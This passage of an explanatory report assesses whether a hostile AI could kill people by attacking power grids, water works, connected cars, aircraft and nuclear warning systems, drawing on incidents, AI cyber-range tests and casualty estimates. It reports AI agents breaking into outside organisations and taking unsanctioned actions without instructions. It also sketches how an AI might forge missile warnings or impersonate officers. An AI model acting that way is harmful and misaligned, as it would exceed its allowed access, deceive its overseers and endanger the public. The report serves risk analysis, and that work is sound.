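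CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes cyberattacks in Poland, timed for a period of snowstorms, on more than 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska says that losing all of them would not have destabilised the national grid. At the heat plant, where suspicious activity had begun in March, security software blocked the destructive program. The attackers stopped a turbine and the water treatment at a smaller plant, but the operators reacted quickly and homes stayed warm.

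Cyberattacks with physical effects remain rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, a company that sells protection against them, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, a figure cited in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which draws on official records, reports that no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid or sent contaminated water to a tap in the country. In the closest cases it describes, attackers made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for 30 to 45 minutes, and operators near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, had to run a pumping station by hand.

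This record is only moderately reassuring about an AI that wanted to kill people, because criminals usually want money and states fear retaliation. Langner thinks Stuxnet's makers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually. A hostile AI might not hold back in this way. But Russia has had skilled hackers and little reason for restraint in Ukraine since 2022, and it has still done most of its damage to the grid with missiles and drones. Hacking would have been much cheaper if it could do the same job reliably.

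The cases support the argument for a surprise attack more than the argument for sudden mass death. Intruders can stay hidden for years. Someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-checking service in 2007, and no antivirus company understood what it was. Chinese state hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years when the US government described their activities in 2024, as Hammer notes. If people can stay hidden this long, it would be surprising if a superintelligence could not.

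### Knowing how to break the machine

Many attackers fail because they don't understand the equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) contrasts two attacks on Israeli targets. Intruders who understood refrigeration manipulated a food producer's system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at water plants, had a component that spread it from computer to computer, but its makers had not finished the part that would have changed the chlorine or pressure. A coding error also made the program delete itself.

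A knowledgeable attacker can do a lot without touching any machinery. Researchers at SentinelLabs uncovered a third program, fast16, parts of which date from 2005. It quietly corrupted the results of engineering simulations, including simulations of the compression and explosives used in nuclear weapons. Whoever wrote it must have known a good deal about weapon design.

AI models have read a large share of the world's engineering textbooks and manuals, so they may weaken this barrier more than any other. In 2013 Langner thought the method behind Stuxnet could be taught in schools and eventually "implemented in algorithms". He also believed that the attackers needed detailed knowledge of Natanz that nobody could have obtained by studying its computers alone. An AI that understands pumps in general may still not know which pump in a particular town has a faulty valve, or which operator checks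 the gauges by eye. It would have to learn such details at every site it attacked, though it could assign a separate copy of itself to each.

### What AI systems have done so far

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company's office network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten.

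In April Mythos Preview failed to complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May a newer version of the model had completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and the office range in 6 of 10. In February the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of hacking task that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond that trend.

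These ranges are easier than real targets. The models started with access to the network, and the tests had no active defenders or security monitoring, a limitation that The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also emphasises. The institute says it cannot tell from these tests whether the models could attack a well-defended system. But completed runs rose from none to three in about a month, which is a strong reason not to treat any current failure as a lasting limit.

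The most direct evidence about machinery comes from tests by Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, which ran two leading models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek news article from InfoCom, reports that the models succeeded in all eight scenarios. In one, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control zone and acted there in a little over 16 minutes. In another, they found a robotic arm and moved it within minutes. When they altered the wrong version of an operator's screen, they identified the one the control room was using and changed that instead.

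Sixteen minutes is far less than the months that human attackers spent in Ukraine and Poland. Faster intrusions give defenders less time to notice them, which weakens one of the best arguments that a surprise attack would fail. But the comparison overstates the models' abilities, because people told them which parts of the network to examine and approved every risky action. The laboratory's motor and robotic arm are also much simpler than a refinery or a national grid. Some simple defences also worked. A local-control setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely in one test, and a controller initially rejected a stop command.

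Planning an attack seems to be easier for AI than carrying one out. The security company Frenos asked ten models to devise attacks on simulated water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90 per cent of the time. Frenos supplied the information about the targets. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access the attacker did not have, and the study did not show that a model could carry out an attack by itself.

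Models can also fail to find weaknesses that nobody has told them about. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that in another Booz Allen study, nine leading models all scored zero when they had to find a real, unknown flaw in a large piece of widely used software. The same models did very well on artificial tests, so it is risky to extrapolate from those tests. The failure is probably not a general limit, since OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 by exploiting flaws that the company's own staff had missed.

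### AI in real intrusions

The clearest case of AI helping an attacker to find industrial equipment is a January 2026 attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown person used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models while breaking into the utility's business network. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the security company Dragos, describes how Claude recognised, without specific guidance, that one computer was a gateway to the industrial systems, and then tried to get in. It failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control network. The company says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt industrial systems, and considers some public discussion of the danger exaggerated. It thinks AI has so far mainly helped attackers work faster and recognise valuable targets.

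In August 2026, US government agencies warned that hackers were using AI to write tools for attacking Siemens controllers, which are common in water works, energy and manufacturing. The agencies judged that the attackers were still studying their targets and developing their abilities, not yet causing disruption, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn of AI-powered attacks on Siemens industrial controllers* (2026). A coordinated attack had hit more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota in July, but researchers suspect an Iran-linked group, and the agencies did not connect it with the AI-written tools.

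In all these cases a person chose to attack. In 2026 AI agents also broke into outside computers without instructions to do so:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.
- Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations, as the company admitted after reviewing its own systems, according to The Star's *When AI goes rogue*.
- Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions during tests at the AI Security Institute, which knows of no real-world harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

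None of these agents is known to have moved a valve or opened a breaker. But together with the laboratory tests, the incidents make it plausible that an AI could soon interfere by itself with a poorly protected water works. They don't show whether it could defeat an independent safety system, keep a large grid switched off while engineers tried to restore it, or do either at thousands of sites at once.

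Similar equipment makes that last requirement somewhat easier to meet. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, but many utilities buy the same few brands of controller, and some never change the factory password. A method that works at one site may work at hundreds. The attackers in Poland exploited this kind of uniformity, and at most of the sites it let them break communications equipment. The physical consequences still depended on how each plant worked.

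### How long does a blackout take to kill?

A power grid can collapse in seconds, as the final stage of the blackout in Spain and Portugal showed on 28 April 2025. No cyberattack was involved. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, and engineers had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. Press reports linked at least seven deaths to it. Three of the dead were members of one family who breathed fumes from a generator, and others had depended on electrical medical equipment.

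The Texas blackout of February 2021 was far deadlier because it lasted for days in freezing weather. More than four million homes and businesses lost power during a winter storm. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from exposure to cold. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning, in fires and road accidents, and from existing illnesses that worsened. Some of these people would have died without a blackout, since the storm itself was dangerous. But official counts can also miss people whose heart or lung disease killed them sooner than it otherwise would have. Before the state published its final count, BuzzFeed News estimated that there had been about 700 more deaths than normal.

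New York's blackout of August 2003 shows the effect of losing power more clearly, because no storm accompanied it. Power was off for about a day in hot weather. In a 2012 study in the journal *Epidemiology*, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in a city of eight million. Most of these people died of disease rather than accidents.

These deaths follow a rough timetable. Some people who rely on a ventilator or oxygen machine are in danger within hours, once its batteries run out. Generator fumes and candle fires also kill on the first day. Hypothermia may take a night or several days, depending on the weather and a person's age. If the outage continues, water pumps and sewage works fail, pharmacies run out of medicines, and fuel becomes hard to get because filling station pumps need electricity.

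Puerto Rico is the best modern example of a blackout lasting months. Hurricane Maria knocked out power across the whole island in September 2017, and some customers waited almost a year to get it back. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the following February, about one person in 1,100. The loss of electricity did not cause all of those deaths. The same death rate worldwide would kill about seven million people, an appalling number but less than a thousandth of humanity.

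A worldwide blackout could be much worse than this. Puerto Rico received food, fuel and engineers from elsewhere, but nobody could send them if every country had lost power. The most alarming well-known estimate comes from William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that can disable electrical equipment. He told Congress in 2008 that the United States might be able to support only about a tenth of its people if it lost its infrastructure and had to survive as a rural economy. He had no historical case to base this on, and his estimate assumes that the infrastructure stays broken for a long time.

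To cause a lasting blackout, an AI would have to do more than open breakers, because crews can close them again within hours. It would need to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, especially the largest transformers, which can take more than a year to build and deliver. Idaho's generator test suggests that hacking can sometimes cause such damage. Nobody has shown that it can do so across a continent, where protective devices and differences between sites would make it harder. A blackout on that scale could become a global catastrophe through famine. But even a permanent one would be very unlikely to cause extinction, because hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity.

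A toxic release from a factory can kill people faster than a power cut can. In December 1984 an accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas that killed thousands of people, many within hours. An attacker who defeated the safety systems at a similar plant might cause a comparable disaster. Such a release is lethal only near the plant and downwind of it, so attacking many chemical plants at once would kill more people but still leave most people out of range.

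### Could AI agents take over the internet?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned of an attack much larger than one on a single plant or country. In his scenario, a swarm of AI agents would take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and the damage could run to billions of dollars. The Los Angeles Times reports that some experts find this far-fetched because the internet has so many separate parts.

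The experts are probably right about a complete takeover. Different organisations run the internet's networks with different equipment and security, and an AI that spread through all of them would be hard to hide. But it could cause chaos without controlling all of them, since so many organisations depend on a few suppliers. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Technicians had to repair many of the machines in person. A hostile AI that controlled a widely used update system could cause similar damage on purpose.

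Even so, a botnet of office computers and home routers would not automatically control any power stations. The agents would still have to get from each company's business network to its controllers, and then get past the safety systems and operators. A botnet might do more harm by disrupting the response to an attack on the grid. Engineers restarting a dead grid need working communications to coordinate power stations and substations over a wide area. If an AI disabled those communications at the same time as the power, a blackout that would have lasted hours could last days or weeks, and more people would die.

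## Could an AI turn cars, aircraft and other vehicles into weapons?

A car can kill in a second or two, whereas a blackout takes hours or days. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 28 metres every second, and a driver needs around a second just to react. If an AI could send a harmful command to millions of moving cars at once, many people would die before anyone understood what was happening. Of all the attacks using everyday machines, this comes closest to killing people "in seconds". But most people are nowhere near a moving car at any given moment, so the number such an attack could kill is fairly limited.

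### How software reaches the wheels

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units. They run the steering, brakes and airbags as well as the lights and radio, and exchange messages over an internal network, as Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* explains. Engineers developed this network in the 1980s, when an attacker would have needed physical access to the car, and did not design it to keep intruders out.

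Manufacturers later began selling connected cars, which exchange data with the manufacturer's servers over a mobile-phone connection. When an owner taps "unlock" in an app, the request goes to those servers, which pass the command to the car. Many manufacturers also use the connection to replace a car's software without a visit to a garage. These over-the-air updates can change the software in a car's control units as well as its maps and entertainment, according to the survey *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019). An AI that controlled the update system might therefore be able to install its own program in every car that accepts updates from that system.

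The harm an AI could do with a car would depend on which functions the car's software can control. Software can cut the power in almost any modern car and brake any car with automatic emergency braking. It can also accelerate cars with cruise control, and it can steer cars with lane-keeping or automatic parking, usually with limits on force or speed.

A fleet-wide attack is an attack on many vehicles at once through the software or servers they share. *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by the American campaign group Consumer Watchdog, argues that such an attack would probably affect only one make, because manufacturers' hardware and software differ so much. Parts shared between makes weaken that protection. UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers* reports that researchers found in 2026 that at least 2.2 million cars of several brands had the same flaw in an anti-theft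 device fitted by dealers. An attacker can use that flaw only to open the doors, and must be within Bluetooth range to do so.

### What hackers have controlled

In July 2015 two American security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and cut its engine from miles away. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the journalist's account of a later test at low speed, when the researchers disabled the brakes and the car slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse.

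Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Fortune (2015) reported that the company knew of no injuries from the flaw. The company also blocked the remote access on the network within a week, without any action by drivers, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million vehicles to install anti-hacking software* (2015). Defenders can therefore also protect a whole fleet at once, if they know about the flaw and still control the network.

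A year later Miller and Valasek made a Jeep swerve at speed, but they had to plug a laptop into it first. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) judged that the attack would be extremely difficult in real conditions.

Many of the weak points are now outside the car. Basu (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,663 reported flaws in automotive software between 2018 and September 2024. A later study by Basu and colleagues examined 413 flaws from 2022 to 2024. The share of flaws in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade, according to Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026). A server flaw can expose far more cars than a flaw that an attacker must exploit from nearby, but it may give much less control over each one.

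| Case | Cars within reach | What researchers could control |
|---|---|---|
| Kia, June 2024 | Any Kia with the right hardware | Locks, engine start, horn, lights, location |
| Subaru, November 2024 | All connected Subarus in the US, Canada and Japan | Locks, engine start and stop, location |
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | One car, starting over Bluetooth | Several functions, including steering |
| One unnamed manufacturer, 2025 | All its connected cars | Gear shifts and engine shutdown while driving |
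| Two unnamed manufacturers, 2026 | All their connected cars in several countries | Locks, engine start and stop, horn, location |
| Volkswagen ID.4, 2026 | One car within Bluetooth range | Heating, wipers, sunroof, location |

The Kia and Subaru flaws would have been more useful for theft or stalking than for killing. Curry's *Hacking Kia* describes an attack that took about 30 seconds and required only a licence plate number, and Curry's *Hacking Subaru* adds that an intruder could have seen a year of each car's movements. According to Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password*, the 2026 flaws gave researchers the same powers as the owner's app, and the manufacturers fixed them about two hours after hearing of them. elbalad.news' *اختراق السيارات برقم اللوحة فقط* points out that these flaws gave no control over steering, brakes or acceleration. TecnoAndroid's *Auto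 connesse* reports that an OpenAI model helped to find one of them.

In the most worrying case, Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) reports that the company's researchers broke into a manufacturer's systems through a contractor and could reach every connected car the manufacturer had sold. They could force a gear change or switch off the engine while somebody was driving. Outsiders cannot check the claim because Kaspersky, which sells security products, has not named the manufacturer. The report does not describe control of the steering or brakes, and a driver whose engine cuts out can usually still steer and stop, with more effort.

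The Nissan Leaf attackers did gain control of the steering, but they had to be near the car to begin (newmobility.news, *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering*, 2025). Nobody has publicly shown control of steering across a whole fleet. Kaspersky's result suggests that this is no longer far off, and AI systems are quickly getting better at hacking.

### When whole fleets stopped

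A single fault has already affected many driverless taxis at once. When a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. They could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for a human employee to confirm it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

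A more dangerous failure followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with cars passing on both sides. There were some collisions but no reported injuries. The police blamed a "system malfunction", and *The day the robotaxis froze* (Tech Brew, 2026) attributes such failures to the cars' dependence on central cloud systems. In July, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

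Buses may have a similar vulnerability. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a Chinese-made electric bus and concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop it remotely. Ruter found no sign that anyone had done so.

None of the robotaxi failures was an attack, but they show that central faults can immobilise a fleet. Using a fleet to kill people would be much harder. Engineers program driverless cars to stop when something goes wrong, so an AI that merely broke the system would cause a traffic jam. To cause deaths on a large scale, it would have to keep the cars moving and override the software that avoids collisions.

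### Where the figure of 3,000 deaths comes from

Consumer Watchdog estimated in 2019 that an attack on American cars at rush hour could kill about 3,000 people, roughly the death toll of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It worked with car-industry engineers who stayed anonymous to protect their jobs. They imagined an attacker who secretly infects cars over weeks or months with a program that disables the brakes and airbags at a set time.

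The engineers assumed that 80 per cent of vulnerable cars would be infected, 7 per cent of cars would be on the road at the busiest moment, and 80 per cent of the infected cars on the road would crash. Ordinary American accidents kill about one person per 200 crashes. Multiplying these together gives

0.80 × 0.07 × 0.80 × 1/200 ≈ 1/4,500,

or one death for every 4,500 vulnerable cars. A large manufacturer sells about three million cars a year in the United States, so an attack on one year's cars would kill about 670 people.

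Consumer Watchdog reaches 3,000 deaths by raising the rate to one death per 1,000 cars. It reasonably argues that deliberate steering, disabled airbags and overwhelmed ambulances would make the crashes deadlier, but it gives no calculation for the new rate. With the other assumptions unchanged, one crash in 45 would have to kill someone. The claim that 80 per cent of infected cars would crash is also a guess.

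The estimate could still be too low, because a flaw might affect more than one year's cars. The United States had about 50 million connected cars in 2019. If an attacker could have reached them all, about 11,000 people would have died at the lower of the same two rates and about 50,000 at the higher.

The World Health Organization estimates that road accidents kill about 1.19 million people a year worldwide, or nearly 3,300 a day. An attack that killed 3,000 Americans in a few minutes would be one of the worst in the country's history, but it would kill fewer people than the world's road accidents do on an average day.

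### Gridlock would limit the killing

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) studied what would happen if hackers stopped many cars at once. The physicists treated this as a geometry problem, in which a road closes completely when stopped cars in neighbouring lanes happen to be too close together for anyone to drive between them.

For a two-lane road, the chance of this is

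*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *n*).

Here *n* is the number of stopped cars in each lane, so *n* × *n* is the number of pairs with one car from each lane. The chance that a given pair blocks the road is *p*, which is about 2.8 per cent on a one-kilometre stretch if drivers need 14 metres between the centres of the two cars to get through. Six stopped cars in each lane make 36 pairs, which gives a little over a 60 per cent chance of a blockage. In bumper-to-bumper traffic, six is fewer than one in twenty of the cars in each lane.

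Vivek and colleagues applied the model to Manhattan and found that about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane would split the street network into disconnected pieces. Each of the four largest manufacturers accounted for about a tenth of registered vehicles. Stopping one manufacturer's cars at rush hour would have more than a 40 per cent chance of splitting the network, and stopping two manufacturers' cars would almost certainly do so. People in much of the city would then lose access to hospitals and fire stations.

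The study does not estimate deaths, and its hacked cars stop without crashing. But its result also implies a limit on attacks that do make cars crash, because wrecks block roads too. In a busy city, the first collisions would soon trap the remaining cars. Most deaths from impact would therefore come in the first minutes. Later deaths would come more slowly, as blocked roads kept ambulances from reaching people.

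Some protections in cars involve the same trade-off. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), a follow-up study, notes that a compromised car may enter a safe mode, which makes collisions less likely but worsens local traffic jams.

### An upper bound

The number of people in vehicles limits how many occupants an attack could kill. Andreas Schafer and David Victor compared travel surveys from many countries in 2000 and found that people spend about 1.1 hours a day travelling on average. Some of that time is on foot, so one hour a day in vehicles is a generous assumption. At that rate, about one person in 24, or 4 per cent of humanity, is in a vehicle at an average moment. Killing all of them instantly would leave about 96 per cent of people alive.

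An AI could choose a busier moment. Consumer Watchdog estimates that about 19 million vehicles are on American roads at peak times. At 1.5 people per vehicle, that would be just under a tenth of the population, in a country that depends heavily on cars. Rush hour also comes at different times around the world, so an AI could not strike during every country's peak at once.

Many of these vehicles have no internet connection. Trend Micro, a security company, quotes a forecast of 700 million connected cars by 2030, which would be a little under half of the world's cars, lorries and buses. The forecast is old and may be wrong, so the calculation below rounds the share up to half. It also assumes that an AI has broken into every manufacturer's cars and that every connected vehicle on the road crashes.

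| Step | Assumption | Number | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | One hour a day each | 330 million | 4% |
| People in connected vehicles | Half of all vehicles connected | 165 million | 2% |
| Connected vehicles on the road | 1.5 people in each | 110 million | |
| Deaths at the ordinary accident rate | One per 200 crashes | 550,000 | 0.007% |
| Deaths at Consumer Watchdog's raised rate | One per 45 crashes | 2.4 million | 0.03% |

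These death rates may be too low for cars deliberately aimed at people. In Nice in 2016, one man drove a lorry into a crowd and killed 86 people within minutes. But even if each of the 110 million vehicles killed everyone inside it and one pedestrian, about 275 million people would die, or 3.4 per cent of humanity. Crowds also gather only in certain places, and people who saw cars hitting pedestrians would go indoors.

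The loss of transport afterwards might kill more people than the crashes. Consumer Watchdog thinks it could take months to confirm that connected cars were safe again, and deliveries of food and other necessities would be badly disrupted in the meantime. Older, unconnected vehicles would still work, which would make a complete collapse of deliveries much less likely. Any famine would also take weeks or months to kill people.

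### Passengers in the air

Airliners carry far fewer people at any moment. Passengers take about five billion flights a year, according to the International Air Transport Association. If the average flight takes two and a half hours, about 1.4 million people are in the air at once, or less than 0.02 per cent of humanity.

Aircraft can also kill many more people on the ground. In September 2001, hijackers used four airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people. About 10,000 airliners could carry those 1.4 million passengers. If each killed as many people as the average hijacked aircraft did in 2001, about 7.5 million people would die, or roughly 0.1 per cent of humanity.

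Taking over that many airliners would be very hard. Consumer Watchdog, a severe critic of carmakers, says the aviation industry carefully avoids connecting dangerous machines to the internet. Two pilots can also respond if an aircraft behaves strangely, though they may not be able to override every fault. A single flaw can affect a large fleet of aircraft, as it can with cars. In November 2025, Airbus told airlines to correct a flaw in the flight-control computers of about 6,000 aircraft after one had suddenly lost height. But technicians had to fix most of the aircraft on the ground, one at a time, so there was no central server from which an AI could have sent a harmful update to all of them in flight.

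### Defences, and the effect of automation

The most reliable defence for a car is to separate the parts that connect to the internet from the parts that control its movement. Consumer Watchdog wants complete separation and, until then, a 50-cent switch that would let drivers disconnect their cars from the internet. Many manufacturers instead install a gateway, a computer that controls which messages can pass between the two networks. A gateway is more convenient because it allows over-the-air updates, but it can have flaws.

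Manufacturers can also divide up the networks outside the car. In the Manhattan model, if 20 separate networks each served 5 per cent of connected cars, a hacker who broke into one would have less than a 10 per cent chance of splitting up the city. A human gang might struggle to break into several networks at once. A superintelligence could assign copies of itself to all 20, which would weaken this defence, but it would also have 20 chances to make a mistake that somebody noticed.

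Signed updates are another safeguard. The manufacturer attaches a cryptographic signature to each new program, and the car rejects any program without a valid one. This stops an intruder who controls only the delivery server. It fails if the intruder steals the signing key or alters the program before the manufacturer signs it.

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage the risk of hacking throughout a vehicle's life as a condition of selling it in countries that apply the rule. It has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The United States does not apply it, and it does little for older cars. Consumer Watchdog calculated that a safer design would take about 18 years to reach half of the vehicles in use, even if every manufacturer began work on it immediately.

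Drivers are also a defence. In most cars, the brake pedal is still linked to the wheels hydraulically and the steering wheel mechanically. Software can interfere with both in some cars, but a driver who steers or brakes against it makes a crash less certain.

Automation is slowly removing that last defence. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, and some new cars steer by electrical signals alone. Waymo served five American urban areas at the beginning of 2026 and 15 cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). It had only about 2,500 vehicles at the start of the year, a tiny part of the world's traffic, but the number of cars that software can drive will probably keep rising, so an attack in 2040 could kill far more people than the same attack today. It would still reach only people who were travelling or near a road. Even if every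 vehicle were driverless and people spent two hours a day in them, about 92 per cent of people would be outside a vehicle when the attack began.

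## Could an AI start a nuclear war?

Nuclear weapons could kill far more people than hacked cars or power stations. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 4,000 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles kept on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. An AI would not have to build or transport these weapons, but it would have to get past the people who control them.

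An AI might launch nuclear weapons itself or deceive people into launching them, or a state might give it part of the decision to launch.

### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects attack and orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons. Much of it is secret, and it differs between countries. The American system is the best documented.

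Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within about a minute of launch, and ground radars pick up the missile several minutes later. Most of this stage is automated. Software separates launches from other sources of heat, tracks each object and predicts where it will land. Satellites and radars work on different physical principles, so a fault in one should not produce a matching signal in the other.

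Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, then have a few minutes to say how confident they are that the attack is real. They compare the satellite and radar data and call the sensor sites. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the warning systems as semi-automated because they detect and track possible launches but rely on people to interpret them.

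If the threat still looks real, commanders brief the president over a secure line. Computers have helped prepare the strike plans, but only the president can order a nuclear attack, and he does not need anyone's agreement. If he wants to launch land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, he may have less than ten minutes to decide.

The president proves his identity with a code printed on a card. Officers at a command post turn his choice into a short coded message, and machines encrypt it and send it to the crews.

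In each underground launch centre, two officers compare the message with codes they keep in a locked safe, then turn their keys together. A launch normally requires crews in two separate centres to do this. The missiles can launch within a few minutes of the president's order. Submarines take longer, perhaps 15 minutes, and also require several people on board to act.

### Could an AI launch the missiles itself?

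To launch American missiles, an AI would have to forge an order that the crews accepted, or bypass the crews and command the missiles directly. A forged order would need valid codes, some of which exist only in sealed packages. Bypassing the crews would mean defeating equipment designed so that no single person can fire a missile. Isolation from the internet also offers some protection, though the Stuxnet worm showed that someone can carry a program into an isolated system.

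Old technology has given some protection too. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that relays nuclear orders. A computer with few functions gives an intruder little to exploit. The United States is now modernising its nuclear command and control, and the new systems will run much more software.

In October 2010 a badly seated circuit card cut off a base in Wyoming from 50 of its nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. The crews could not monitor the missiles, but the fault did not bring them any closer to launch. An AI that broke into such a system would probably find it much easier to prevent a launch than to cause one.

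There is no public evidence that an AI has ever entered a nuclear command system. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times. A superintelligence might be able to steal the codes and forge an order, but crews would have to believe the order, so even this plan depends partly on deceiving people.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

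On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data simulating one had got into the computer that ran the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected any missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

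On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, though this may overstate his role, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

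Both alarms failed a check against other sensors. People also had good reason to doubt that an attack would come without any crisis before it, and a simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the chance of a real attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a convincing false warning. If a real attack always triggers a warning, then when a warning arrives,

chance that the attack is real ≈ *p* / (*p* + *f*).

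Suppose a convincing false warning happens on one day in a thousand. In calm times, the chance of a real attack might be one in a million per day, so a warning has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in a hundred, the same warning has about a 91 per cent chance of being real. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that an AI could not count on a false warning alone and would be much more likely to succeed if it created a crisis first.

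### Deceiving people into launching

In an AFP article carried by Prothom Alo, Stuart Russell said that an out-of-control future AI could "convince people to initiate nuclear war, including by hacking into early warning systems". He stressed that such fears are not about current systems.

The Cold War false alarms were accidents, so nobody had tried to make them convincing. An AI that forged an attack deliberately could show hundreds of missiles instead of five, with satellite and radar data that agreed. When officers telephoned the radar sites, it could answer in an imitation of a colleague's voice. The AI would have to control several separately built networks at once, which would be very hard. But it would not need launch codes, and it would have to fool only one nuclear-armed country, because once that country launched its missiles, the other side would detect a real attack.

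The deception would also have to work quickly. If the forged missiles were due to land in half an hour and nothing exploded, everyone would know the warning was false. A leader could defeat this plan by waiting. If the attack were real, the United States might lose most of its land-based missiles, but its submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate. Being able to retaliate after waiting is probably the best protection against a forged warning. An AI that learned to track submarines would weaken that protection, and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, considers what would happen if AI made submarines easy to find.

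An AI could also use slower forms of deception than a false missile warning. It could sabotage a pipeline and frame a rival state, forge a general's messages, or give biased advice to officials who had come to trust it. Each of these could push two countries towards war, but the AI would have much less control over the result, since leaders have backed away from many crises that looked likely to end in war.

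### Handing over part of the decision

The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was designed to let Soviet forces retaliate even if a first strike had killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a researcher, and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on command systems.

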